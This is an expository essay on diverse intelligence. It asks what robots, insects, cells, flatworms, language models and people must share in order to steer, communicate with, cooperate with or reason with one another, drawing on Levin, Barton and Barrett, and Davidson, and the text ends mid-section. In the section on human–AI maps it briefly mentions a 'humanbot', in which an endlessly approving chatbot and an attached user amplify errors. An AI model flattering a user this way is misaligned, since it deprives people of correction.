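# What Different Kinds of Minds Must Share to Relate to Each Other

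## The question, the beings it concerns, and what counts as an invariant

Diverse intelligence is a field that compares very different kinds of agents, including animals, single cells, robots, software and mixtures of these. In one example, José Halloy and co-workers put autonomous robots into groups of living insects and gave the robots the chemical cues, movements and patterns of contact that the insects use to interact. The insects responded to the robots as they did to other insects. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mixed groups made collective decisions the way all-insect groups do, and that the robots could sway a decision even when they were in the minority.

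The robot and the insect needed only a few matching signals for this. They share no ancestor or tissue, and the robot wants nothing that the insect wants, if it wants anything. They would need more in common for the insect to inform the robot of something, and probably more still for the two to work towards an outcome that both favour. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much more they would need, and whether bodies so different can supply it.

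The same question comes up for several groups of beings. Artificial life covers programs, chemical mixtures and machines that researchers build to behave in lifelike ways, such as Lenia, a simulated world in which blurry patterns move around and hold their shape. Biobots are self-moving constructs built from living cells, such as xenobots (frog cells) and anthrobots (human cells). A hybrot is a robot or simulated body controlled by living neurons, which usually sit in a dish and exchange signals with the machine through electrodes. Solé and colleagues also use the word for machines with plant or fungal parts. AI systems range from game-playing programs to large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. Modified humans are already common. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, the Tufts University biologist Michael Levin counts people with cochlear implants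 or insulin pumps among them, and expects later devices to add senses that no human has had.

An agent, here, is a system that acts to bring about some states rather than others. Its embodiment is the body, senses and means of action through which it interacts with its surroundings, which can be virtual. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, counts an avatar in a simulated world as a sufficient body. Levin extends the idea to a liver, which he describes as navigating a space of chemical and physiological states rather than a landscape, and to a language model, which he says has a kind of body in the users who move money because of what it wrote.

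The boundary of an agent is sometimes unclear. Solé and colleagues treat a xenobot as part of a larger network that includes the experimenters, the AI tools that help design it and the laboratory's robotic equipment. Anyone asking what a xenobot has in common with a frog first has to decide whether "the xenobot" means the clump of cells or the whole network.

### Four kinds of relation

The robots among the insects were steering them. Steering means that one agent changes what another does, and it requires no reply or consent. Levin describes a 24-hour treatment that sets off a year and a half of leg regrowth in a frog. He speaks of communicating with the cells, but the procedure doesn't depend on any reply from them, and it fits the definition of steering well enough.

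In communication, one agent produces a signal and another uses it to find something out. Barton and Barrett's *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* cites monkeys that hear the alarm call for a particular predator and make the escape that suits that predator. In cooperation, each party adjusts what it does to bring about an outcome both favour. A programmer and a language model writing software together are an example, if the model favours anything. Solé and colleagues say such pairs last only as long as the two sides' goals and behaviours overlap.

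A mutual relationship is one in which each side counts the other's claims as reasons. Suppose a man stops drumming at midnight because his neighbour says she cannot sleep, and he expects her to give his complaints the same weight. If he had stopped because she cut off his electricity, she would have steered him without her claim counting as a reason.

What two agents must share depends on the relation between them. The robots needed the insects' cues but not their appetites. Yampolskiy says that communication requires a common protocol, culture or environment, and that two minds understand each other if they produce similar outputs from the same inputs. The second condition is too strong for many ordinary cases. For example, a shepherd's whistle works because the shepherd and the dog do different things when they hear it. The relations also don't form a hierarchy in which each one includes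 everything below it. Two strangers can cooperate with hardly any signals, as when they carry a table downstairs without speaking, and two enemies can exchange clear messages without agreeing on any outcome.

### Invariants, and four tests for them

In mathematics, an invariant is a property that stays the same while something else changes. On graph paper, the distance between the points (0, 0) and (3, 4) is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the paper is turned a quarter turn anticlockwise about the first point, the second point moves to (−4, 3). Both of its coordinates have changed, but the distance is √(4² + 3²), which is still 5. The same is true for a turn through any angle, so distance is invariant under rotation. Distance is not invariant under enlargement, because doubling every length moves the second point from (3, 4) to (6, 8), ten units away. Angles are invariant under enlargement. The Stanford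 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* gives a similar example of a figure with two matching halves, which is invariant under left–right reflection. The letter A is such a figure, but it is not invariant under a quarter turn.

A claim that something is an invariant is incomplete unless it says which changes leave that thing the same. For minds, Levin's *Patterns are alive, and we are living patterns* names material, origin, and scale in both size and time as things that can vary. The body can vary too. A capacity or a value, such as learning from experience or avoiding damage, might stay fixed. A complete claim would be that learning stays the same when the material changes, which someone can check by comparing mice, slime moulds, and silicon.

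The parallel with geometry is loose in two places. First, a rotation acts on a single pair of points, whereas a comparison of an octopus with a person involves two different things. Only experiments that alter one agent's body, as some work on hybrots and altered animals does, come close to a rotation. Second, one can prove that every rotation preserves distance, but a claimed invariant of minds rests on a sample of cases, and a single counterexample would refute it.

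Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, define two terms that help specify how far we can generalize from such a sample. A function is multiply realizable if it can be implemented in many ways, and substrate-independent if it does not depend on any specific structure, material or medium. Feathered and membranous wings show that flight is multiply realizable, but not that a wing could be made of any material. Much of the evidence about unusual minds is limited in the same way. It adds another system that can learn or decide, but does not establish full substrate independence.

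A proposed invariant has four tests to pass:

- Its statement must not name a material or a species, because that would settle the matter in advance.
- Somebody must be able to measure it.
- It must exclude some systems, since a property of everything is trivial.
- It must include some unfamiliar systems, or it is parochial, a description of the minds people already knew.

Rouleau and Levin's main objection is that scientists speak of learning in animals but only of "adaptation" in slime moulds and amoebae, even where, they say, measurements do not distinguish the processes. They propose defining each function by a countable response and treating what the system is made of and where it came from as irrelevant.

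Measuring this is harder than it sounds. Barton and Barrett point to a large comparison of executive control (roughly, the ability to hold back an impulse) across many species. The tasks relied on sight and movement, and the species differed greatly in how sharply they see. A low score could mean a lack of restraint or poor eyesight, so a test can favour some species even if its description names none. Barton and Barrett find the same bias in language, where writers have called crows "feathered apes" but nobody describes apes as a kind of crow.

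The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a good case for the test of exclusion. Experimenters let it grow over a network of channels with food at some of the junctions, and it forms short, well-connected routes between the food. Solé and colleagues describe the result as the minimum of an energy function, ½ Σ (L/D) Q², summed over all the channels, where L is a channel's length, Q is the flow through it and D is its conductivity, meaning how easily fluid passes. The flow into each junction must equal the flow out, except at the sources and sinks that the experimenter sets. Flow through a long or poorly conducting channel adds more to this energy, so routing flow through short, open channels keeps it low.

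But the same equation also describes electric current in a network of resistors, which spreads out so as to waste the least power. If "finds an efficient route" is the invariant, the network of resistors has it too. Including the mould but excluding the resistors requires a further condition, such as that the system alters its own channels in response to past flow. The mould does this by growth, whereas ordinary resistors have a fixed D. Solé and colleagues themselves deny that the mould works out the answer in any representational sense; the route comes from the organism together with the network that people laid down for it. Critics of broad definitions worry that "cognition" will end up applying to anything that organises itself.

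### Common inheritance

Some properties pass all four tests but are shared only through common inheritance. All known life shares ancestry, so when a mouse and a person both learn to avoid a place where they were hurt, they may have inherited the ability from the same ancestor. If so, we can learn about that ancestor from the likeness, but little about minds in general. Common inheritance is the main source of error in the search for invariants.

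Language models have a different kind of inheritance. Developers train them on human writing, which is why Levin calls them chimeras. If a model sorts virtues or colours the way its users do, the first explanation to consider is that it is a good imitation. Swarm robots coordinate through simple local rules and marks left in their surroundings, a method their designers took from ants and termites. Biobots and hybrots have new bodies, but their living material is older. A xenobot has a novel shape and an old frog genome, and a hybrot's neurons come from an animal.

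The camera eye is the usual example of likeness without inheritance. Octopuses and vertebrates both have a lens that throws an image onto a retina, but their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had, at most, very simple light-sensitive organs. The retinas also differ in a way that fits separate origins. Vertebrate nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes a blind spot, while octopus nerve fibres leave from behind, without a gap. The two eyes do share some inheritance, because both catch light with proteins from the same ancient family. But the image-forming lens evolved twice, which is some evidence that the laws of optics allow only a few good ways to see sharply.

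Barton and Barrett require some idea of the ancestral state before anyone can establish convergence, because convergence means that two lineages moved apart from that state and later came to resemble each other. Octopuses are a good case for study, since their large nervous systems evolved independently of those of vertebrates. Language models are a harder case because they all learned to write from human writing. A likeness between a model and a person is therefore stronger evidence of convergence when it also appears in systems trained on material that people did not produce.

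Artificial life only partly solves the problem, even though it lets researchers start evolution afresh. Barton and Barrett cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who observed that AI researchers tend to do most of the intelligent work before the machine starts, by deciding which details of a problem to leave out. The same is true of anyone who chooses a simulated world and the measure of success in it.

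Minds can still relate through inherited likeness. A person and a language model can exchange messages because the model was trained on human text, and how the likeness arose makes no difference to the exchange. But it is a mistake to generalize from that pair to every possible pair.

### Maps of possible minds

The idea of charting minds goes back to the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, who published "The structure of the space of possible minds" in 1984. According to the science writer Philip Ball (2022), Sloman wanted his colleagues to stop assuming a single boundary between things with minds and things without. Sloman described a space with many breaks and many extremes, with thermostats at one extreme, and wrote that it "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". In Yampolskiy's summary, the work has a descriptive part, which surveys what different minds can do, and an exploratory part,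 which tries to explain those abilities by their underlying mechanisms. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) took up the phrase in *The Space of Possible Minds*, and includes in the space extraterrestrial minds and forms of intelligence that could have evolved but never did.

Yampolskiy argues that the space of possible minds is infinite because a mind whose favourite number is N can always be copied and the copy's favourite changed to N + 1, which makes it a different mind. A difference in favourite number doesn't affect whether two minds can get along, but an infinite space does rule out studying all minds one by one. The practical approach is to pick a few dimensions and place known systems along them, as biologists do with body shapes in a morphospace.

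Solé and colleagues do this three times over.

| Space | What it holds | Axes |
|---|---|---|
| Basal | Systems without a nervous system, such as bacteria, slime moulds and xenobots, plus a few neural ones to mark the edges | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity |
| Neural | Animals with neurons, insect colonies, robots and other artificial agents | Agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents |
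| Human–AI | Pairs of a person and an artificial system | Complexity of the AI, human feedback control, depth of exchange |

In the neural space, ant colonies combine simple members with dense interaction. Artificial systems cluster at high computation and low agency, with a wide gap between them and organisms. That gap depends a good deal on what the agency axis measures. Solé and colleagues define agency through a viability function V, which measures how far a system is from breakdown by starvation, collapse or damage. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the system's expected total viability over some period under that rule. Agency is |∂J/∂π|, or how much J changes when the policy changes. A bacterium scores high because it soon dies if it stops seeking food. A chess program scores close to zero, since it goes on existing even if it plays badly.

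This definition does well on the four tests. It names no material, it could in principle be calculated, and it counts bacteria as agents but not stones. But it measures agency by survival, and most machines are designed so that their existence does not depend on their actions. Part of the gap therefore comes from using survival as the measure. If "agent" is used more widely to mean a system that brings about some states rather than others, the chess program qualifies and the gap shrinks.

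Solé and colleagues are inconsistent about one axis of the human–AI space. Their text lists human feedback control, but the caption to their drawing replaces it with human cognitive complexity. The difference matters for a region they call the humanbot, where a person has grown so attached to an endlessly approving chatbot that the pair amplifies errors it ought to correct. They stress that this can happen to people of any ability. Since loss of feedback control distinguishes the humanbot from a healthy partnership, the two would land in the same place on the caption's axes.

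All three spaces have large empty regions between the clusters. Solé and colleagues attribute them to the contingencies of evolution, to physical constraints and to the limits of design, but we can't tell from an empty region alone which of these explains it. They say the gaps in the basal space do not mark impossible forms, since evolution has tried only a narrow set of designs and laboratories build what their equipment makes easy. The upper region of the human–AI space, which combines a complex machine with rich conversation, was largely empty until language models arrived, and someone who drew the map in 2015 might have wrongly concluded that such systems were impossible.

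The size of a void also means little. Solé and colleagues place systems relative to one another and state that the basal space has no metric, so we can't say that one void is twice as wide as another. They also grant that some of the axes depend on each other. A void can indicate a combination that nobody has seen, which somebody might try to build. If many people tried by different methods and all failed, that would be evidence of a constraint.

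The crowded regions are at least as useful for finding invariants. When systems with different histories occupy the same point on an axis, and inheritance does not explain why, their shared position is worth testing as a possible invariant.

### The case for divergence

Barton and Barrett would object to putting any system on the map. Placing an octopus and a person on a common axis assumes that both have some amount of a thing called cognition, and that it is separable from arms, hands and eyes. They reject this assumption because they think the ways an animal senses and moves are part of its cognition. Since bodies differ enormously across the tree of life, they expect minds to differ too.

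Barton and Barrett's longest example is the octopus. Most of its neurons lie in its arms, and an amputated arm keeps making complex exploratory movements. The motor regions of its central brain lack the orderly map of the body that mammals have. Octopuses are also mostly solitary and short-lived, unlike the large-brained vertebrates psychologists compare them to. Barton and Barrett conclude that similar pressures have produced little similarity in intelligence.

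In the A-not-B task, a baby watches someone hide a toy at place A several times, then sees the toy go to place B, and often still reaches for A. A baby who fails can pass if an experimenter puts weights on its arms partway through, or stands it up instead of sitting it down. Only the baby's bodily situation has changed, so the task must measure brain and body together, although psychologists have read it as a test of whether the baby has a stable idea of the object. The baby may still have an inner record of where the toy went, but that record may be only one of the things that decide where it reaches.

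Barton and Barrett accept that behaviour converges. Complex, centralised brains arose separately in chordates (the group that includes vertebrates), cephalopods and arthropods, all lineages with complex movement. Animals in general must also string actions together to reach a reward, guided by feedback. But Barton and Barrett reject the inference from the same behaviour to the same internal process. An invariant that describes what agents do can survive this objection, while one that describes how they do it is harder to defend. Steering seems to require only the right behaviour, as it did for the robots among the insects, but it is much less obvious that a mutual relationship could rest on behaviour alone.

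There are five competing views about what relations between unlike minds require. Levin and others who study diverse intelligence hold that all agents have enough in common to relate to each other, because they all pursue goals and share traits such as vulnerability to damage and a limited perspective. The second view is that nobody can understand another speaker without sharing most of that speaker's beliefs and standards of reasoning. The third is that understanding and concern depend on having a living body, one that must keep itself going. The fourth is that a connection counts as a relationship only if each side can answer to the other for what it does. The fifth, and least demanding, is that agents with little else in common can live together well if their interests are compatible.

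## First view: pursuing goals is what all agents share

Levin draws on control engineering to argue that all agents share a feature. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) sets out a framework, TAME, whose key invariants are goals and stress. A goal here is a state that a system returns to or reaches despite disturbance. Stress is the system's response to its distance from that state.

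He arrives at these two partly by ruling out the alternatives. Engineers can already connect living neurons to a robot, in proportions ranging from a brain with a few electrodes to a machine with a few neurons. Anyone who believes that only living things have real goals has to say how many living cells the robot needs, and Levin has found no convincing answer. He concludes that material and origin are poor guides to what a system can do. Goals are easier to check, because an experimenter can disturb the system and see whether it recovers. He also expects one vocabulary for all agents to be useful in practice, much as it helped Newton to use one word, gravity, for the fall of an apple and the motion of the moon.

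### From a thermostat to a salamander's leg

A thermostat has a setpoint, the temperature it is set to maintain. If the setpoint is 20 °C and the sensor measures the room at 17 °C, the circuit compares the two and switches on the heating. The thermostat keeps measuring, and switches the heating off when the room reaches 20 °C. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the cycle starts again.

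A living cell runs the same cycle on its membrane voltage, the electrical difference between its inside and outside. When the voltage drifts, the cell opens or closes ion channels, pores that let charged particles through, until the voltage is back in range. In an animal, the correction can take longer and involve memory. For example, a hungry rat may walk to where it found food yesterday.

Cells can also combine their loops. Gap junctions, small channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells, let electrical changes pass directly from one cell to the next. According to Levin, connecting cells enlarges every part of the loop. The group measures conditions over a wider region, its setpoint becomes a whole pattern, and it corrects errors by growing or moving tissue. If a salamander's leg is cut off at any point along its length, the remaining cells rebuild the missing part and stop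 when the leg is complete.

Levin's best evidence that this regrowth involves a setpoint, and is not just a fixed series of chemical steps, comes from planarian flatworms, which regrow a whole body from a fragment. A worm's tissues carry a pattern of voltages that indicates how many heads to build. Researchers changed this pattern with treatments that act on ion channels, and the treated worms still had one head and normal gene activity. But after a cut, the middle piece grew a head at each end, and its own fragments did the same after later cuts in plain water. The genes had not changed, and a different electrical treatment restored one-headed regrowth. So the setpoint can differ from the body's present state, and someone can change it without rebuilding the machinery, as with a thermostat.

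Levin also asks how well a system reaches the same state from different starting points. His group made tadpoles with eyes, nostrils and jaws in the wrong places. As the tadpoles matured, these organs moved along abnormal paths, sometimes overshooting and coming back, and mostly ended up where they would be on a normal frog's face.

### The cognitive light cone

If thermostats, cells and people all pursue goals, we can compare them by how large their goals are. Levin marks the largest goal that an agent can work towards on a diagram with distance on one axis and time on the other. He borrows the diagram's name from relativity, where the light cone of an event contains everything that a signal from it can reach.

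A bacterium follows the sugar concentration immediately around it and remembers for minutes at most. A rat can remember where it found something sweet and plan a route there, but Levin thinks it cannot care about what will happen in the next town in two months. A person can store sugar for next week's cake. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) gives the example of a person campaigning to keep world food prices stable over the next century, a goal that extends beyond her own lifetime.

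The cone covers only an agent's goals, not how far it can sense. A person can see a star without having any goal that concerns it. Pezzulo and Levin also include dimensions besides space and time, such as the variety of means an agent has and the range of others it takes into account. One dimension can increase without the others. A honey bee navigates over long distances but probably doesn't plan far ahead, so it would be a mistake to rank a bee and a rat by a single number.

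Of the four tests for an invariant, measurement is the hardest for the light cone to pass. The two months and the next town are Levin's illustrations, not experimental results. It is also easy to confuse a goal with an effect. A squirrel buries nuts in autumn and eats them in winter, but winter may still lie outside its cone, since the squirrel may bury nuts only in response to shorter days. To find out, someone would have to take some of the buried nuts and see whether the squirrel made up the loss.

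### Problem spaces and the worms in barium

Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, shift attention from the goal to the skill of reaching it. They argue that all agents share some competence at reaching preferred regions of a space, meaning a set of states with some measure of how alike any two are. The states can be places, body shapes or patterns of gene activity. For a cell, one such space has an axis for every gene, and the cell's position on each axis is how actively it uses that gene. The cell moves through the space by turning genes up or down. Fields and Levin follow William James, who described intelligence as a fixed goal with variable means. A dog that walks away from its food to get round a fence is more competent in this sense than one that keeps pushing at the fence.

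The main example in Chis-Ciure and Levin's *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* is a planarian flatworm in barium, from an experiment by Emmons-Bell and co-workers. Barium blocks the channels through which potassium leaves cells, so nerve tissue can't control its electrical balance. About 83% of the worms lost their heads within three days. They stayed in the barium, and after about 15 days a bud of new tissue appeared. By day 37 they had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. Worms that then spent 30 days in fresh water lost the tolerance, and a second dose destroyed their heads within a day, so the change was not a genetic mutation.

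Fields and Levin argue that evolution can't have prepared worms for barium, since worms don't encounter it in the wild. The cells also divide too slowly to try gene settings at random and keep only the cells that survive, and there are too many combinations to try them all. So some shortcut must lead the cells to a setting that works.

Fields and Levin acknowledge that nobody knows what the shortcut is. They suggest that the cells may treat barium as another case of a familiar problem, a disturbed membrane voltage, and reuse an old response. That would be a real ability to generalise, but it would make the novelty of barium less impressive. The size of the feat is also unclear. Fields and Levin write that only a handful of gene transcripts differ between normal and adapted heads, while Chis-Ciure and Levin, citing the same experiment, put the number at about 2,700, or 1.98% of those on record.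 If thousands of genes change and nobody knows which of them matter, we can't say that the worm picked out the right few. The cells do return to working order after a severe disturbance, which is all that a goal in the control sense requires, but we don't yet know whether they search for the solution.

### Changing the map

Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, propose that all agents share two equally important processes, navigating a space and remapping it, both driven by the repeated reduction of error. Remapping means revising the internal picture of the space, which an agent must do to learn. When a rat enters an unfamiliar room, its hippocampus, a brain region involved in finding the way, forms a new map. The immune system reshuffles gene segments to make antibodies for invaders the body has never encountered.

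They find the same pair in AI. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, which is its position in a space of meanings. In a sentence about an animal that didn't cross the road because it was too tired, successive layers of the model adjust the position of the word "it" until that position reflects both the animal and the tiredness. A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, moving towards an image like those it was trained on. Programs that give a language model tools and a task are closer to animals, since they update their representation of the task as results come in and use it to choose the next action.

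Adding remapping is useful because it separates agents that only move through a space from agents that also learn about it. A thermostat, for example, never changes its map. But remapping is hard to tell apart from navigation in the worms, the case that matters most to this view. Fields and Levin describe the worms' new gene activity as a move through a space, while Hartl and colleagues describe the same change as a redrawing of that space. One sign of a redrawn map would be a faster recovery the second time. The worms' tolerance, at least, was gone after a month in fresh water.

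The AI cases also don't show that error reduction arises independently wherever there is an agent. Engineers designed these systems to reduce error, and the language models learned from human writing. The cases do show that the two processes can run without living tissue, which is evidence of multiple realizability.

### Measuring the search

Chis-Ciure and Levin have tried to put a number on competence. They compare the agent with a blind searcher that moves at random through the same space, under the same constraints and at the same cost per step. Search efficiency is

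K = log₁₀ (expected cost of the blind search ÷ expected cost of the agent's search).

An agent that does no better than chance has K = 0, and each additional unit means the search is ten times more efficient. Suppose a glove lies under one of 1,000 flowerpots. Someone who lifts pots at random, without remembering which ones they have tried, needs 1,000 lifts on average. If a dog needs ten, its K is log₁₀(1,000 ÷ 10) = 2. If the random searcher never lifts the same pot twice, their average falls to about 500 and the dog's K falls to 1.7, even though the dog still needs ten lifts.

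Their first biological case is an amoeba that travels 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, towards a chemical signal. They estimate that an amoeba moving blindly would need 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, based on measurements of how randomly moving amoebae spread out. They put the real amoeba's time at 100 seconds, which gives a K between 2.18 and 2.30. But 100 seconds may be too short, because they also report that the amoeba puts out a projection about 3 micrometres long every 15 seconds or so. If each projection carried it forward by its full length, the trip would take about 500 seconds and K would be roughly 1.5.

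The barium worms have a K of about 21. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that a new head needs the right change in ten of the 2,700 responding genes, which gives 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets of ten. They also assume that 100,000 stem cells each try one set every 30 hours. At that rate, trying every set would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, but the worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds.

They call this estimate very conservative, and restricting the blind search to genes already known to respond does lower K. But the figure of ten is an assumption that no experiment supports, and K depends heavily on it. The last two rows below repeat the calculation with fewer genes and change nothing else.

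| Genes that must change together | Possible sets | K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 21 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 3 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10⁶ | 0.1 |

With two genes, the worm does hardly better than chance. K would also fall if many different sets worked, because a blind searcher would find one sooner. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as the blind search used to calculate it, and they see merit in a formula that people can't use without stating their assumptions. That is fair, but because K depends on those assumptions, we can't use a K of 21 for a worm and 2 for an amoeba to judge which is the better problem-solver.

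### Which kind of influence works

Levin arranges systems along what he calls an axis of persuadability, according to the easiest way to change what they do. To change a mechanical clock, someone has to know in detail how its parts work and alter them. To change what a thermostat does, they only need to know how to change the setpoint. An animal learns from reward and punishment, so a trainer doesn't have to rewire its brain directly. Researchers have taught pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, which nobody could do by adjusting a pigeon's neurons one at a time. People are at the far end of the axis, because hearing a good argument can change their plans and values.

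A system's place on the axis has to be found by experiment, because people can misjudge it in either direction from appearances. Reasoning with a thermostat has no effect on it. In the other direction, someone who assumed that only genetic engineering could give a flatworm a second head would have missed the voltage pattern, which turned out to be much easier to change. Levin's rule is to try the different methods and see which gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge.

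The results so far are uneven. Resetting a setpoint works in flatworms. In computer models of gene networks, repeatedly pairing two inputs produces something like the conditioning of Pavlov's dogs. But in 2022 Levin still listed the idea that tissues could learn to build a particular structure through reward and punishment as an untested prediction. Chis-Ciure and Levin also cite a review by Loy and co-workers, who found that experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms have clear limits and do not always replicate.

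### From stress to care

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) extends the light cone to concern for others. It defines stress as the gap between the present state and the best one, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the ability to find ways to relieve it. An agent's sensors at first measure only its own condition. If some of them come to measure another's condition, and the agent acts to reduce that other's stress too, then relieving it has become one of the agent's goals and its light cone has grown.

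What an agent cares about can differ from what it can affect. A woman may care about a sister she can't reach, and she may be able to knock over a stranger's bicycle she doesn't care about. Doctor and colleagues want to use the scope of an unfamiliar being's care to judge what relationship is possible with it and what we owe it, instead of its appearance or origin, which people use now.

To care about another, an agent needs the goal of reducing the other's stress as well as an outward-facing sensor. An agent can have goals of its own without having that one. An interrogator, for example, may follow a prisoner's distress closely in order to increase it.

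Levin suggests that when a developing organ is in the wrong place, its stress signals spread to the cells around it, which make way because doing so reduces the signal they receive. This works because all the cells inherited the same stress molecules, so each reacts to its neighbour's stress as it would to its own. A person and a robot share no such molecule, so somebody would have to build the connection, or each would have to learn what counts as trouble for the other.

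### Levin's list of shared features

In his essay on the space of possible minds, Levin says that all active agents act and perceive in goal-directed loops, can be damaged from outside, have unreliable internal parts, want to know and understand the world, and have a limited perspective because they are finite. He believes these shared features are enough for very different beings to live alongside each other. He doesn't go through the evidence for each feature, and his other work supports some much better than others.

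The feedback loops have the best support, which comes from salamanders, tadpoles and flatworms. These animals are related, and their cells all use ancient ion channels and gap junctions, so common inheritance may explain why their loops are so alike. A thermostat shares no ancestry with them but performs the same function, so the function does not depend on living material.

Every agent we know is vulnerable and finite, but so are stones. These properties are informative only when combined with a goal. Damage matters to a system that has a state to maintain, and the light cone describes where a particular agent's limits lie.

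Unreliable parts are a stranger choice for a feature that all active agents share, because in the same essay Levin contrasts living bodies with today's AI and robots, which he says are made of reliable parts with little agency of their own. He also says he isn't claiming that current AI uses the key principles behind agency in living things. Either today's AI systems are not active agents in his sense, or not all active agents have unreliable parts.

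The idea that all agents share a desire to understand has only partial support. Pezzulo and Levin write of a basic drive for information even in primitive systems, and Fields and Levin argue that a system can't keep reducing its prediction errors without probing its surroundings. That may well be true of bacteria and rats, but a thermostat has a goal and doesn't explore its surroundings.

### Thermostats and observers

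Many people object that if a thermostat has goals, having goals can't mean much. Levin replies that complex goals must have evolved from simpler ones, and that tracing them back far enough leads to something that looks like mere physics. He calls the simple feedback circuit the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. He also denies that everything has goals. A thermos flask keeps tea hot and lemonade cold, but thermodynamics is enough to predict this, and supposing that the flask knows which is which doesn't improve the prediction.

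A gradual series can begin at zero, which weakens the argument from evolution. Flight, for example, also evolved in small steps, starting with animals that could not fly. Levin also weakens his own example when he writes that a kind of minimal goal-directedness runs through all of physics, since the thermos would then have a goal too. His view is stronger if he says that having a goal requires a setpoint, a measurement and a correction. On this definition, the thermostat has a goal and the thermos doesn't, and a person differs from a thermostat in the size of their goals and the variety of their means. All agents then share goal pursuit, but the similarity is minimal.

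A second objection is that goals depend on the observer. Levin says that any estimate of a system's intelligence reveals as much about the observer as about the system. Fields and Levin allow that several observers may describe the same cells using different problem spaces, all equally useful. This is a problem for treating goal pursuit as an invariant, because the goal then changes with the observer.

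Levin, developing Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, replies that such descriptions still have to pass experimental tests. Someone who thinks that genes alone fix the number of heads will wrongly predict that a treated flatworm regrows a single head. A claim about goals has to specify its problem space, just as K needs a specified blind search, but once the space is specified, the claim isn't a matter of opinion. Levin also counts the agent among its own observers, so its goals need not exist only for outsiders.

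### What shared goal pursuit makes possible

Goal pursuit makes an unfamiliar agent much easier to steer. If the agent corrects a disturbance, the experimenter learns which state the agent is keeping constant, and can then try to reset that state or use it as a reward. The agent doesn't have to know anything about the experimenter. Most methods on the axis of persuadability are like these.

In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, Levin answers the charge that his framework is only about prediction and control. He writes that the framework looks like control at the simple end of the axis, but towards the other end it becomes a two-way relationship, in which people let themselves be vulnerable to the other and benefit from its agency. Such a relationship is worth having, but it doesn't follow from both sides pursuing goals, since a wolf and the sheep it hunts share every feature on Levin's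 list.

The light cone does give a useful limit on cooperation, because two agents can work towards an outcome together only if it lies within both of their cones. A farmer can't get a rat to join in her plans for next year's harvest. She can train it day by day in ways that serve those plans, but then she is steering it rather than cooperating with it. Levin describes the body in much the same way, as a larger system that shapes its cells' options so that they serve its goal without understanding it.

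Communication requires signals that both sides can use. Cells in a body inherited shared signals, but agents without such an inheritance do not gain them just by pursuing goals.

A mutual relationship requires still more, because each side has to be open to argument, and Levin says that this requires an agent able to comprehend arguments. The philosopher Fred Adams, whose criticism Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss, asks for inner states that can be mistaken and that represent a thing under one description and not another, as when someone knows the morning star without knowing that it is Venus. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that the flatworm's voltage pattern represents two heads while the worm has one. This shows that a stored state can differ from the present one, but not that the worm could take the same fact in two ways, which it would have to do before anyone could give it a reason to see the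 matter differently. If one thermostat in a room heats to 24 °C and another cools to 18 °C, each keeps moving the temperature away from the other's goal, and neither can treat the other's setting as a reason to change its own.

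## Second view: understanding requires shared beliefs and reasons

An agent has to know what somebody is claiming before it can treat the claim as a reason. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) asked how two speakers who start with no common language can understand each other's claims. He answered that they must already agree about most ordinary things and reason in broadly the same way. Davidson worked out what one speaker has to assume to understand another at all, whereas Levin looks for what agents share by disturbing them and watching them recover.

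### One equation with two unknowns

Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has no dictionary, no guide and no idea what the speaker believes. He called her task radical interpretation. She can hear the speaker's sentences and see what is happening when he says them. Ellis points out in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson also assumes she can tell when the speaker holds a sentence to be true.

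Suppose the interpreter and a stranger are standing in a yard when a goat wanders in. The stranger says, "Miru ka." The interpreter points at the goat and repeats, "Miru ka?" and he answers, "Sen." When the goat has gone, she asks again, and he answers, "Vash." After a dozen similar exchanges, she concludes that "sen" marks agreement, "vash" marks disagreement, and "Miru ka" means that there is a goat here.

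But her evidence fits other theories just as well. "Miru ka" could mean that there is a wolf here, if the stranger takes every goat for a wolf. It could even mean that the yard is empty, if he believes the yard is empty exactly when a goat is in it. More goats wouldn't help, because all three theories predict the same answers. Which sentences he holds true depends on both what they mean and what he believes, and she knows neither, so many combinations of the two fit his answers.

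To get any further, she has to fix one of the unknowns, and Davidson fixes belief. She assumes that the stranger is mostly right about plain matters, such as whether there is a goat in front of him, and then works out what "Miru ka" means from the circumstances in which he holds it true. This assumption is the principle of charity, and a spy listening to an enemy needs it as much as a friend does. Davidson (1974) wrote in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that "charity is forced on us".

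The principle also covers reasoning. Suppose the stranger answers "vash" to "Ul miru ka" whenever he answers "sen" to "Miru ka", and the other way round. The interpreter will guess that "ul" means "not". This guess depends on the stranger being consistent, because if he believed both a sentence and its denial, his answers wouldn't show which word expresses denial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls the two halves of the principle correspondence (the stranger's beliefs match his surroundings) and coherence (his beliefs match each other).

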